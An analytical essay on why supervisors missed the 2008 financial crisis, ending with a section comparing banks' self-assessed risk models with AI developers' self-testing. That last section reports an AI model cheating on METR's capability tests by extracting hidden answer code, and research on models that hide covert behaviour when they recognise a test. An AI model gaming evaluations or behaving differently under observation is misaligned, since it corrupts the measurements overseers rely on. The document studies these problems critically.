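By 5 September the Fed had decided to request the information from Lehman. Four days later, staff at the New York Fed circulated a list showing that Lehman had more than 1.3 million derivative deals and that ten lenders provided 80% of its tri-party repo financing. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

The exact number of Lehman's derivatives contracts remains unclear. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put it at more than 900,000. Fleming and Sarkar give the same figure in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, a study published by the New York Fed, but note that the managers of the bankrupt estate variously reported 906,000, 930,000 and 1,178,000. Metrick (2019) uses 906,000, under 6,120 master agreements. The sums used to calculate the payments came to about $35 trillion, or 5% of the world total. That figure greatly overstates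 what was at stake, because the two sides of a contract usually exchange only the payments. In January 2011 the estate listed derivatives claims of about $45 billion.

Asking for everything in August might not have been enough. Once Lehman was bankrupt, its estate had to match its records of trades with those of each firm on the other side, value the trades and agree a payment. Fleming and Sarkar give its progress:

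| Date | Master agreements with matched trade records | Master agreements finally settled |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2009 | 45% | 6% |
| 5 November 2009 | 61% | 17% |
| 30 September 2010 | 95% | 46% |
| 31 March 2011 | 99% | 59% |
| 31 December 2012 | – | 84% |

These figures overstate how long Lehman would have needed to give a regulator a list, because the estate was dealing with firms that could gain from a dispute. But the estate reported three different totals for its own trades, so it probably did not have a reliable list ready.

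A routine return, collected from every dealer each quarter since the calm years, would have avoided the delay. It would also have avoided sending a signal about any one firm, because every dealer would have received the same request. By August 2008 officials had to choose between going without the data and possibly starting the run they feared by asking for it. Lehman's managers similarly avoided planning for bankruptcy because they believed the plans might bring it about.

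### Reviews that the SEC and the Fed did not exchange

The SEC and the Fed worked together on tests of whether the investment banks could survive a run, and both had access to the same data. Yet each later said that the other had kept its analysis to itself for months, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The Fed told the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner that the SEC had declined to share two reviews, one comparing the investment banks' cash positions and the other their exposure to commercial property. The SEC replied that these were unfinished drafts. Because both reviews covered several banks at once, they were the kind of work that firm-by-firm supervision had lacked.

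The SEC and the Fed signed an agreement on exchanging information in July 2008, more than three months after Bear Stearns collapsed. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said the Fed had also been reluctant to share, partly because it feared that banks would be less open with it if they thought it would pass what they said to the SEC, which could take them to court. A rule requiring full sharing might therefore have left both agencies with less information.

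Courthouse News reported that Anton Valukas, Lehman's bankruptcy examiner, thought better communication would have raised concerns earlier than the last weekend before the bankruptcy. He said the SEC had authority over Lehman but lacked the skills, while the Fed lacked the authority. His point about skills is persuasive, but the Fed was already concerned. On 25 June, its own test had shown that Lehman would lose $66 billion in a run and had only $51 billion to meet it. The missing reviews might have shown how many other banks were in the same position, but the Fed did not need them to know that Lehman was in danger.

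At Citigroup, the gap between what the agencies knew was wider. The OCC, which supervised the national bank, had noticed some of the weaknesses in the bank's controls over CDOs years before the losses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found no sign in the New York Fed's documents that its examiners, who covered the parent company, knew of them independently. The OCC and the New York Fed both blamed a 1999 law that made it harder, though not impossible, for a supervisor to examine parts of a group that another agency oversaw.

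### Public figures that officials misread

According to de Larosière and colleagues, annual issues of American asset-backed securities rose from $337 billion in 2000 to more than $1,250 billion in 2006. Many officials took this growth as evidence that banks were passing their risks on to others. But the figures would have looked the same if banks had been buying one another's securities. The mistake came partly from a gap in the data collected on who held the securities.

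Some errors are harder to excuse by a lack of data. In June 2007 two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns collapsed after investing heavily in mortgage securities. The Fed discussed the collapse and thought the funds "relatively unique", although the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that many others were exposed to the same risks. Supervisors also missed a rise in leverage that banks' annual reports showed, because they relied on risk-adjusted measures.

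Publishing a figure does not ensure that it is accurate, either. Lehman's accounts for August 2008 showed more shareholders' equity than a year earlier. On 12 September, bankers from the largest firms met at the New York Fed and could not agree whether Lehman was solvent. None of them believed Lehman's valuation of its property assets, and its equity would have been wiped out if those assets had been worth half the stated value. Even with data on every contract, officials would still have had to guess the price of assets that hardly anyone was buying.

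### The data powers that the inquiries asked for

Turner wanted authorities to have the power to gather information on all significant unregulated financial firms, such as hedge funds, so that they could judge risks to the whole system. He also thought regulators should be able to impose capital and liquidity rules on such firms if they became bank-like and threatened stability. The FSA would require more information from banks on key risks such as liquidity, and do more to compare firms with each other.

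De Larosière and colleagues wanted hedge fund managers to register, and to report their strategies and borrowing. They also proposed that the IMF run an early warning system, with an international map of risks and a register of credit.

Both European reports also recommended central clearing for credit default swaps. A central counterparty places itself between the two sides of each trade, so that a firm has one net position with it instead of many with other dealers. It collects collateral and can see every position it clears. Lehman's bankruptcy is good evidence for the idea. Fleming and Sarkar found that firms whose trades with Lehman were centrally cleared mostly got their money back, while many of its over-the-counter partners lost heavily. But central clearing suits standard contracts, and AIG's swaps on CDOs were far from standard. It also exposes everyone who uses the central counterparty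 to the new risk that it fails.

In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories, central databases that regulators can search. The United States put this into law in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the EU followed in 2012. Dodd-Frank also created the Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, which collects and standardises data for a council of regulators and can subpoena it from firms. Regulators also introduced the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each company, to match a firm's records across databases. Lehman had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. With these tools the New York Fed could have answered many of the questions it had in August 2008, but gaps remained. The investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021, after using derivatives with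 several banks to build huge positions in a handful of shares without any of the banks knowing the total. The banks lost more than $10 billion. American rules requiring firms to report that type of derivative took effect only in November of that year.

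## Whether supervisors could not see the danger or chose not to act

Supervisors lacked much of the information they needed before 2008, but not all of it. The Federal Reserve, for instance, knew that mortgage lenders were mistreating borrowers and had the legal power to stop them. The inquiries disagree most over cases like this. Some members thought officials had failed to recognise the danger, while others thought they had recognised enough of it and held back. The remedy depends on which view is right. Officials who misread the system need better analysis and people who will argue with them, but officials who see a danger and leave it alone need a duty to act, or protection from whoever is pressing them not to.

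### The belief that markets correct themselves

Turner's review for the FSA put most weight on supervisors' faith in self-correcting markets and in banks' own managers. Supervisors also believed that open wholesale markets, free of interference, protected customers best. Turner called the label "light touch" a caricature, because the FSA had clear rules and enforced them. A supervisor who held these beliefs could work hard and still miss the danger. If the board is the better judge of strategy, the supervisor's job is to check that the board gets good reports, and a bank growing fast on short-term borrowing can pass that check.

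In April 2006 the IMF praised the spreading of credit risk, which shows how widely people held this belief. It even thought that commercial banks might have become less vulnerable to credit losses or an economic shock. By August 2007, banks had begun to distrust one another's credit.

Yet some people at the IMF had doubts. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, told a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole that financial innovation might have made the world riskier. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told the same audience that Rajan's premise was largely misguided. Turner acknowledged that other parts of the IMF's reports often warned that credit was growing too fast in several countries. Rich countries in particular often ignored those warnings. The IMF's directors, who represent member governments, had to approve its reports, which could soften criticism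 of powerful members.

In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published a study of the fund's advice from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators found few clear warnings and much praise for American and British finance. They blamed groupthink and a general assumption that a large, rich economy was unlikely to have a financial crisis, which fits Turner's account. But they also found that some staff feared for their careers if they dissented strongly, and that economists had little reason to challenge the governments of large countries. Shared belief therefore explains only part of why the IMF gave so few clear warnings, because some people who did not share it kept quiet.

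The best evidence that people did not see the danger comes from those who lost by missing it. In October 2008 Alan Greenspan told Congress that he had found a flaw in his view of how the world worked, because he had expected lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders. Many bankers also held large amounts of their own firms' shares. Wallison (2011) argued in *Dissenting Statement* that virtually everyone in finance had failed to foresee the crisis, and doubted that any of the hundreds of experts the Commission interviewed had been confident enough to bet real money on a crisis. That goes too far, because the Commission interviewed Michael Burry, whose hedge fund had begun buying insurance against losses on subprime securities in 2005. A few investors had therefore read the mortgage data correctly, although they could bet against subprime securities without foreseeing the collapse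 of the whole system.

### Warnings that led to no action

De Larosière and colleagues thought that officials had noticed the growing risks but that nothing had obliged them to respond. Top policymakers disagreed about how serious the problem was and what to do about it. Early warnings had little effect, and the group considered most of them weak.

The group also said that competition between financial centres made each country's supervisors reluctant to act alone. Suppose one European country had raised the capital that its banks must hold against mortgages. Its banks would have had to charge more, and foreign banks could have taken their customers through branches that the host supervisor had little power over. Supervisors could therefore see the danger and have the power to act, yet still conclude that acting alone would lose their country business while much of the risky lending continued.

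De Larosière and colleagues listed tools that a country could have used without agreement from others, such as making banks build up reserves in good years, limiting the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, and changing taxes that encouraged people to borrow. Authorities had hardly used any of them. The group did not accept the usual defence, that nobody can be sure a boom is a bubble until it bursts, as a sufficient reason for doing nothing. Extra reserves cost relatively little if the boom turns out to be sound, so officials can justify them without being certain that it is a bubble.

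The warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight, because after a crisis people remember the ones that came true and forget the rest. In 2005 and 2006, many economists worried mainly that foreign investors would stop financing America's trade deficit and that the dollar would collapse. The dollar rose in the worst months of 2008, so an official who took that warning seriously would have prepared for the wrong crisis. The group admitted that its diagnosis was easy to make with hindsight and that many causes, such as low interest rates, were outside bank supervisors' remit. It still concluded that supervisors had not performed well in their task of preventing crises.

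The group was stricter with American supervisors than with European ones. European supervisors had to work out how much subprime risk had reached their banks from another continent, but the group thought the Americans should have been able to see that mortgage lending standards were falling and to stop the decline.

### The Federal Reserve's power over mortgages

The central conclusion of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority was that the crisis was avoidable, because there had been plenty of warning signs and regulators had "ample power in many arenas" that they chose not to use. According to the FDLP's notice, Congress had required the Commission to examine how far regulators had enforced their requirements or failed to.

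Their prime example is the Federal Reserve's power over mortgage lending. In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act, which gave the Fed alone the power to ban unfair or deceptive mortgage practices by any lender, including nonbanks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Fed did not use this power aggressively, although problems in subprime lending were a known concern. In 2000 Citigroup bought Associates First Capital, the second-largest subprime lender. In 2004 the Fed fined Citigroup $70 million for lending violations but made only minimal changes to the general rules.

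The warnings were specific. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's notes cite a June 2000 report in which the Treasury and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) recommended ways to curb predatory mortgage lending (loans on abusive terms that borrowers could not afford). They also cite a January 2002 speech on the subject by Fed governor Edward Gramlich.

Fed officials argued for caution because they worried that a broad ban would also stop fair loans, since nobody could write a rule that caught only the bad ones. Fewer people with poor credit records would then have been able to buy homes. The difficulty was real, but the Fed overcame it in July 2008, when it used the same law to forbid lenders from making high-priced mortgages without considering whether the borrower could repay. By then most subprime lenders had closed or stopped lending.

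This is the strongest evidence of unwillingness in any of the three inquiries. The Fed knew about the abuses and had the power to stop them. Protecting borrowers was reason enough to act, even without a theory of the financial system, and tighter lending rules would also have reduced the number of bad loans that banks around the world later held. The Fed's reluctance is compatible with the shared belief Turner described, because officials who trust lenders to look after their own interests will see little need for a ban.

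### Citigroup and the limits on the Fed

The majority also said that the SEC could have required more capital at the investment banks in its voluntary programme, and that the New York Fed and other regulators could have restrained Citigroup. The Fed defended its supervision of Citigroup by pointing to the 1999 law that limited its examinations. *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff draft that the commissioners had not approved, explains these limits, known as "Fed-Lite". They restricted the Fed's authority to examine, demand reports from or set capital requirements for subsidiaries regulated by the SEC or state insurance regulators, and required the Fed to rely on those regulators' examinations as far as possible.

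According to the staff's figures, Citigroup had assets of $1.86 trillion at the end of 2009. The SEC supervised its main securities trading company, which had $314 billion, or about 17%, and the OCC supervised its national bank, which had $1.16 trillion. The Fed and others supervised the rest, including the consumer lender CitiFinancial and many foreign businesses. Fed-Lite is therefore at most a partial excuse. The Fed supervised the parent company, and in 2005 it had barred Citigroup from large acquisitions until the bank improved its controls. It lifted the bar about a year later, when the bank was still increasing its exposure to mortgages.

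Testimony from inside Citigroup suggests instead that supervisors did not see the danger. The bank's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a $40 billion position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention. The co-head of its investment bank said he had spent a small fraction of 1% of his time on them. If the bank's leaders thought these securities were harmless, examiners who relied on the bank's own view of its risks were likely to think so too. So regulators failed to understand the largest danger at Citigroup, and were too lenient about the weaknesses they did understand.

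The majority suspected that the industry's political influence also made supervisors lenient. Between 1999 and 2008, the financial sector reported spending $2.7 billion on lobbying the federal government, and people and committees connected with it gave more than $1 billion to political campaigns. This spending shows that the industry thought influence was worth buying, but not that the money changed a particular decision. The Fed was also harder to influence this way than most agencies because it does not depend on Congress for its budget.

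### What officials knew about mortgages and about the system

The majority's findings support both explanations. They wrote that officials ignored warnings, but also that the agencies lacked a clear grasp of the system they oversaw because important markets were opaque. They found that senior officials did not recognise that the end of the housing boom could threaten the entire financial system. In the summer of 2007, Ben Bernanke and Henry Paulson, the heads of the Fed and the Treasury, assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. Those assurances would have been reckless if the two men had expected a collapse, since events were bound to prove them wrong within months.

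The two findings are consistent if they refer to different dangers. Officials had good evidence from about 2000 that some lenders were cheating borrowers, and they did too little about it. Hardly any official saw that losses on these loans could stop banks in Frankfurt and London from lending to one another. That risk depended on who held the securities backed by the loans, how they had funded them and how many would sell at once.

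This weakens the claim that the crisis was avoidable but does not refute it. The claim can mean that officials had the legal power to prevent the crisis or greatly reduce it. The evidence for this is good, because they could have raised capital requirements and tightened mortgage rules. The claim can also mean that officials should have known these steps were necessary. The evidence supports this for mortgage lending, but is much weaker for the danger to the system as a whole.

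### The dissent that blamed a global credit bubble

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, thought the majority had listed everything that went wrong without separating the main causes from the minor ones. They traced the credit bubble to foreign savings that had pushed interest rates down, and to investors everywhere who accepted too little reward for risk. Those investors may have misjudged the risks, got caught up in a bubble or become more willing to gamble. The dissenters thought American monetary policy might have added to the bubble but had not caused it.

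The dissenters compared countries. Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland also had housing bubbles, some larger than America's, and some of them made little use of American-style mortgage securities. Large financial firms failed or needed rescue across Europe, under different regulators and often stricter rules. The dissenters reasoned that a cause found only in the United States could not explain a crisis that hit many countries. They asked how the financial industry's influence in Washington, or Greenspan's dislike of regulation, could have led to bank failures in Belgium, Denmark or Switzerland.

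The argument is a good check on explanations that rely on one American agency or law. It also led the dissenters to give more weight to some causes, above all weak international standards for capital and liquidity. They still found fault with regulation, writing that ineffective supervision partly explained Countrywide's irresponsible lending and AIG's failure, and that nonbank lenders had flourished where state rules were weak.

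But the comparison does not rule out regulatory failure. American supervisors' mistakes could do damage abroad because foreign banks bought American mortgages. The German bank IKB failed in 2007 largely because of American subprime securities, so a regulator in Washington could have prevented many of its losses. Regulators in different countries can also make the same mistake. The FSA held much the same beliefs about markets as Greenspan did, which answers the dissenters' question about his ideology.

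Their figures also allow a role for national policy. The dissenters quoted Bernanke's finding that foreign money flows explained about 31% of the differences between countries in house price growth from 2001 to 2006, which leaves more than two-thirds to other causes. In the same January 2010 speech, Bernanke argued that better regulation would have been the right response to the housing bubble.

Thomas told a congressional committee in February 2011 that each of the dissenters' ten causes was necessary for the crisis and that together they were sufficient. Taken literally, this supports the majority more than the dissenters intended, because removing any one of the causes would have prevented the crisis. The ten include reckless mortgages and banks with too little capital, and American officials had power over both. The dissenters actually object to the claim that more regulation in general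 would have worked. Thomas, Hennessey and Holtz-Eakin warned in a newspaper article that such simple stories would lead to mistaken policies. That is reasonable, but the Fed's mortgage rules were one specific measure, not more regulation in general.

In their dissent, Hennessey and colleagues blamed the leaders of failed firms for appallingly bad risk management. They concluded that some of these managers had knowingly bet their firms on house prices and that others had done so without realising it. They also found that firms able to add up their housing risk across the whole business sold or insured it before prices fell too far. So a firm that looked for this information could have found it, and a supervisor could have asked every large bank to do the same calculation.

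Alan Greenspan, the regulator whom the majority criticised most, shared the dissenters' international view. In *Testimony of Alan Greenspan* (2010), he called securitised American subprime mortgages the immediate trigger of the crisis but traced its roots to 1989 and events abroad. This account may be right, but it also made his own decisions look less important.

### The dissent that blamed American housing policy

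Wallison instead blamed the American government's housing policy, without which, he argued, there would have been no crisis. In his view it had led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages. When the housing bubble ended, these loans defaulted in unprecedented numbers, investors fled from mortgage securities, and banks had to write those securities down.

According to Wallison, the policy began in 1992, when Congress ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support affordable housing. HUD set the share of the mortgages they bought from lenders that had to help people with low or moderate incomes. The main quota rose from 30% to 42% in 1995, 50% in 2000 and 56% by 2008. From 1995, banks also had to show that they were lending to poorer borrowers. Wallison argued that lenders then competed for the same borrowers and could find enough of them only by accepting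 smaller down payments and worse credit records.

He rejected both explanations that divided the inquiries. Congress had tightened bank regulation sharply in 1991, yet strictly regulated banks failed alongside loosely supervised investment banks. He thought it pointless to blame people for lacking foresight, because policymakers "cannot legislate prescience". People failed to see the danger because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had classified few of their loans as subprime, so analysts did not know how many weak mortgages there were.

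If Wallison is right, some officials encouraged lending standards to fall because they wanted more people to own homes, rather than missing the decline or being too timid to stop it. For a while the policy seemed to succeed, as home ownership rose from about 64% of households in 1994 to over 69% in 2004. De Larosière and colleagues, who had no stake in American party politics, partly support this view. They also thought that strong political pressure on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to help poorer buyers had made the bubble worse.

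The argument depends on the 27 million loans. Edward Pinto, Wallison's colleague at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compiled the figures. The last column follows from Pinto's figures.

| Who held or had guaranteed the risky loans, June 2008 | Loans | Amount owed | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 12 million | $1.8 trillion | $150,000 |
| Federal Housing Administration and other federal bodies | 5 million | $0.6 trillion | $120,000 |
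| Banks and lenders under government housing programmes | 2.2 million | $0.3 trillion | $136,000 |
| Private securities and others | 7.8 million | $1.9 trillion | $244,000 |

Wallison stressed the government's share by number of loans, which is 71%. Its share by value is 59%, because private lenders made larger loans. The figures also group very different loans together, since Pinto counted any borrower with a credit score below 660 as subprime, whichever lender made the loan. Min (2011) called Pinto's findings false in a reply for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

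Default rates are a better test than labels. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, the Commission found that 6.2% of the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those in private securities. If these rates held for all the risky loans in the table, about $110 billion of the two companies' loans would have been seriously overdue, compared with nearly $540 billion of the private ones. This estimate is rough because many of the loans had weaknesses other than a low credit score, but it suggests that the private loans, which the government did not require anyone to make, did more of the damage.

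The timing also counts against Wallison's argument. The quotas rose gradually from the mid-1990s, but lending standards fell most sharply between 2005 and 2007, after private securities had grown much faster than the quotas. His claim that housing bubbles elsewhere did little harm does not fit Ireland, where property loans brought down most of the large banks. Hennessey and colleagues, his fellow Republicans, accepted that housing policy contributed but thought it could not explain the crisis alone.

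Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed even though their default rates were fairly low. By the end of 2007 their combined leverage, including the loans they had guaranteed, was about 75 to 1, so a loss of 1.3% would have used up all their capital. Congress had set their minimum capital that low. Their failure is strong evidence against American policy, mainly the policy on capital.

### The FSA and Royal Bank of Scotland

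In December 2011 the FSA published a report that examined its own conduct in another case, the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). The British government had put £45.5 billion into the bank. In October 2007, two months after money markets began to seize up, RBS led a group of banks that bought most of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO for about €71 billion. RBS paid mostly in cash and had very little capital left to absorb losses. Before bidding, its directors had relied on two ring binders and a CD of information.

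The FSA's investigators blamed RBS's directors first, but they also found that the FSA had too few supervisors on the bank and that they had not challenged its capital, its dependence on short-term loans or the takeover. The FSA had no specific duty to approve or reject the deal. It could have used its general power over capital to make the deal much harder, but doing so would have gone against its usual approach. The report attributed that approach to the belief in markets that Turner had described in 2009.

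The investigators also described political pressure, which Turner's earlier review had hardly mentioned in connection with the FSA. In May 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained publicly that people saw the FSA as a serious hindrance to respectable businesses. The report argued that if the FSA had proposed tough capital and liquidity rules before the summer of 2007, critics would have accused it of harming London as a financial centre. De Larosière and colleagues made a similar point about competition between centres. But it is convenient for a regulator to believe that tougher action would have been hopeless, and the FSA never tested this by proposing the rules.

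Supervisors can less easily claim ignorance about RBS than about the general build-up of risk before 2007. When RBS completed its purchase of ABN AMRO, Northern Rock had already suffered a run, and it was clear that short-term funding was unreliable. Even without understanding the whole financial system, the FSA could have asked how RBS would fund a huge acquisition in such a market. It had the information and at least some power to act, but its supervisory habits discouraged it from using them.

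### What happened to strict supervisors

If unwilling supervisors were the main problem, stricter ones should have done better. Spain seemed to support this. De Larosière and colleagues noted in February 2009 that Spain had Europe's most rigorous rules on business that banks kept off their balance sheets, and that dynamic provisioning had given Spanish banks a cushion when the crisis began. But they said only that strict supervision might explain why some banks had fared better, and added that there was no single explanation.

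Spanish banks had largely avoided SIVs and American subprime securities. But Spain had its own huge property boom, and its savings banks, many of them influenced by regional politicians, had lent heavily to builders and developers. As those loans went bad over the next few years, the losses far exceeded the reserves. In May 2012 the government took over Bankia, a merger of seven savings banks. Soon afterwards Spain's European partners agreed to lend the country up to €100 billion for its banks, of which it used about €41 billion. Nearly all of the 45 savings banks Spain had before the crisis merged, failed or became ordinary commercial banks.

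Spain's supervisors were warned about the lending boom. In May 2006 the Bank of Spain's own inspectors wrote to the economy minister to complain that the bank's governor had been too passive about the rapid growth of lending. Spain examined its banks closely and had a tool designed for booms, but it still let the boom continue. Stopping it would have meant demanding much larger reserves when property was creating jobs and tax revenue and the banks were reporting good profits.

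The comparison between countries therefore supports the dissenters' view that differences in strictness cannot be the main explanation, because banks failed under strict and lax supervisors alike. But it cannot show whether the beliefs and methods that supervisors shared were to blame. That would require comparing countries that had them with countries that did not, and nearly every rich country had the Basel rules and examined its banks one at a time.

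Canada comes closest to being an exception. It limited bank leverage and made mortgage insurance compulsory, and its banks needed far less help than those of most rich countries. Both rules were already in force by 2005, so supervisors did not have to predict a crisis or stand up to a bank in the middle of a boom.

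## Whether AI developers' own tests repeat the problem of banks' own models

Canada's leverage limit applied to every bank regardless of its own risk estimate, while the VaR rule let a bank hold less capital if its own estimate was low. An AI developer is in a similar position to a bank under the VaR rule, because it judges its own model and bears the cost of stronger safeguards if it finds a danger.

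Claude Opus 5.5 is a good case for comparing the two arrangements because Anthropic let outsiders test the model before releasing it on 22 September 2026, and published a system card with the release.

### Who builds, runs and checks the measure

The Basel Committee let banks build their own VaR models but fixed what the models had to estimate, including the 99% confidence level. Anthropic, by contrast, sets its own thresholds in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and its staff choose the tests that show whether a model has crossed them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not new ones (CB-2). It also reported that the model was far from replacing its researchers, and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development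 because of AI.

The company can also move the thresholds. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an Anthropic system card, the blogger Mowshowitz criticised a change in version 3.3 of the policy. The threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help people trying to make a new weapon. It is now whether the model can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, which is harder to do. He objected that a lack of experts is only one of many barriers to such a weapon, and that a model could help an attacker past the others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both new weapons and automated AI research.

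Anthropic's revised test for CB-2 is whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and it placed Opus 5.5 below that threshold partly because the model's weaknesses limited its ability to do so. The revision may still have been right, since the first thresholds predate models of this kind. Anthropic also disclosed the change, although its system card called it a clarification. A bank, by contrast, could not have decided for itself that 95% confidence was enough in its risk models.

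In both cases the firm does most of the measuring. A bank calculated its VaR every day, and Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests on Opus 5.5. But a capability test, unlike VaR, can become too easy. If a model solves nearly every problem in a set, testers learn only that it is at least that capable. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the latest models had reached the limit of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, which left the company relying on judgement. He had already noted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that in February 2026 Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out a higher level of risk from automated research, and turned to a survey of its own employees.

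Anthropic also judged Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and the two differed only modestly on chemical and biological tests. This saves work and is reasonable for one release. If a developer did it many times in a row, though, small gains in capability could add up to a large one. Ten gains of 7% would roughly double a score. Anthropic guards against this to some extent by also listing particular weaknesses that the new model still has.

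Anthropic has an internal check, like a bank's separate risk control unit. In the February process, according to Mowshowitz, one team evaluated the model, another criticised the first team's work, a Responsible Scaling Officer received the result and the chief executive decided.

The outside check on Opus 5.5 was more limited than a supervisor's approval. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks. METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any of its thresholds, or to judge whether the model had particular undesirable tendencies. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic was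 therefore entitled to write that outside findings were consistent with its own, but nobody outside the company had confirmed that the model was below the threshold.

| | A bank's VaR model | Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what to measure | The Basel Committee | Anthropic |
| Who built and ran the measure | The bank | Mostly Anthropic |
| Who checked it from outside | Supervisors, who had to approve the model | METR and another evaluator, by agreement with Anthropic |
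| What a high reading led to | More capital, by a formula | Stronger safeguards, by Anthropic's judgement |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for two earlier models. When a bank's own model showed more risk, the bank's capital requirement rose automatically. No formula links an AI developer's test scores to its safeguards, and one would be hard to write, because a score on a virology test does not convert into a sum of money. The developer therefore has more room for judgement on a question where it has an interest in the answer.

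### Three readings of one model's ability

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and works out the length of task the model can complete half the time.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in this way. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as raising the score through bugs in the test or methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

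| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and neither is clearly right. When a model cheats, testers do not learn whether it could have done the work properly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. The middle estimate leaves these attempts out, which removes several of the most informative long tasks and widens its interval. The upper end is more than five years of full-time human work.

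METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but it relied partly on the developer's own measurements.

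The Basel Committee's 2013 exercise also produced very different figures, but those came from several banks' models. METR's figures differed because of a single choice about one set of results. METR published all three readings, while a bank reported only one, and outsiders could not see what other reasonable choices would have produced.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

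### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). During an experimental training run, the model's written reasoning showed this awareness more often, with the rate rising from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that models were less likely to act covertly when they took a situation for a test than when they did not.

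An invented example shows how this affects a safety test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when nothing suggests a test, and never when it recognises one. Testers will measure a rate of 4.9% if it recognises 2% of the tests, 4.0% if it recognises 20.6%, and 0.5% if it recognises 90%. The model's behaviour in real use is the same in all three cases.

The distortion is therefore fairly small at the levels that Apollo and OpenAI found. The direction should worry a tester more, as should the fact that researchers can count awareness only when it appears in the written reasoning. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than it believed.

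Banks' value-at-risk (VaR) figures looked most reassuring when danger was building up, and METR made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It took the model's open misbehaviour as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse, partly because OpenAI had avoided training the model in ways that would teach it to hide its reasoning. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said that evaluators could not determine this with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

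Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model had the best scores of any model so far on its automated behaviour audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. A good score can mean that the model behaves well or that it recognises the scenarios as tests. Anthropic had added longer tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, which should be harder to tell apart from ordinary use, and it acknowledged that its testing still had limits. The scores are some evidence of better behaviour, but they would be stronger evidence if outsiders could see how often the model's reasoning referred to a test.

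### Anthropic's rating of its own research

On 17 September 2026, five days before it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its models perform. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached this level for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, the level at which the AI does large parts of the work under close direction.

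Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the company conceded there was no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carried a risk. A bank's model estimated the risk of assets that did not depend on how the model worked, but a weakness that Claude models share could affect both the research and the rating of it. The resulting figure could be too high or too low, and nobody outside the company can yet tell which.

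The 26% figure is consistent with the company's claim that AI has not doubled its pace of development. If the index measures shares of working time, the work Claude leads now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before, then work that once took 100 days would take 74, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. To double the pace, the other 74 days of work would have to fit into 50, so people and AI working together would have to be about 1.5 times as fast as people alone. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the work it does not lead, which is difficult to estimate.

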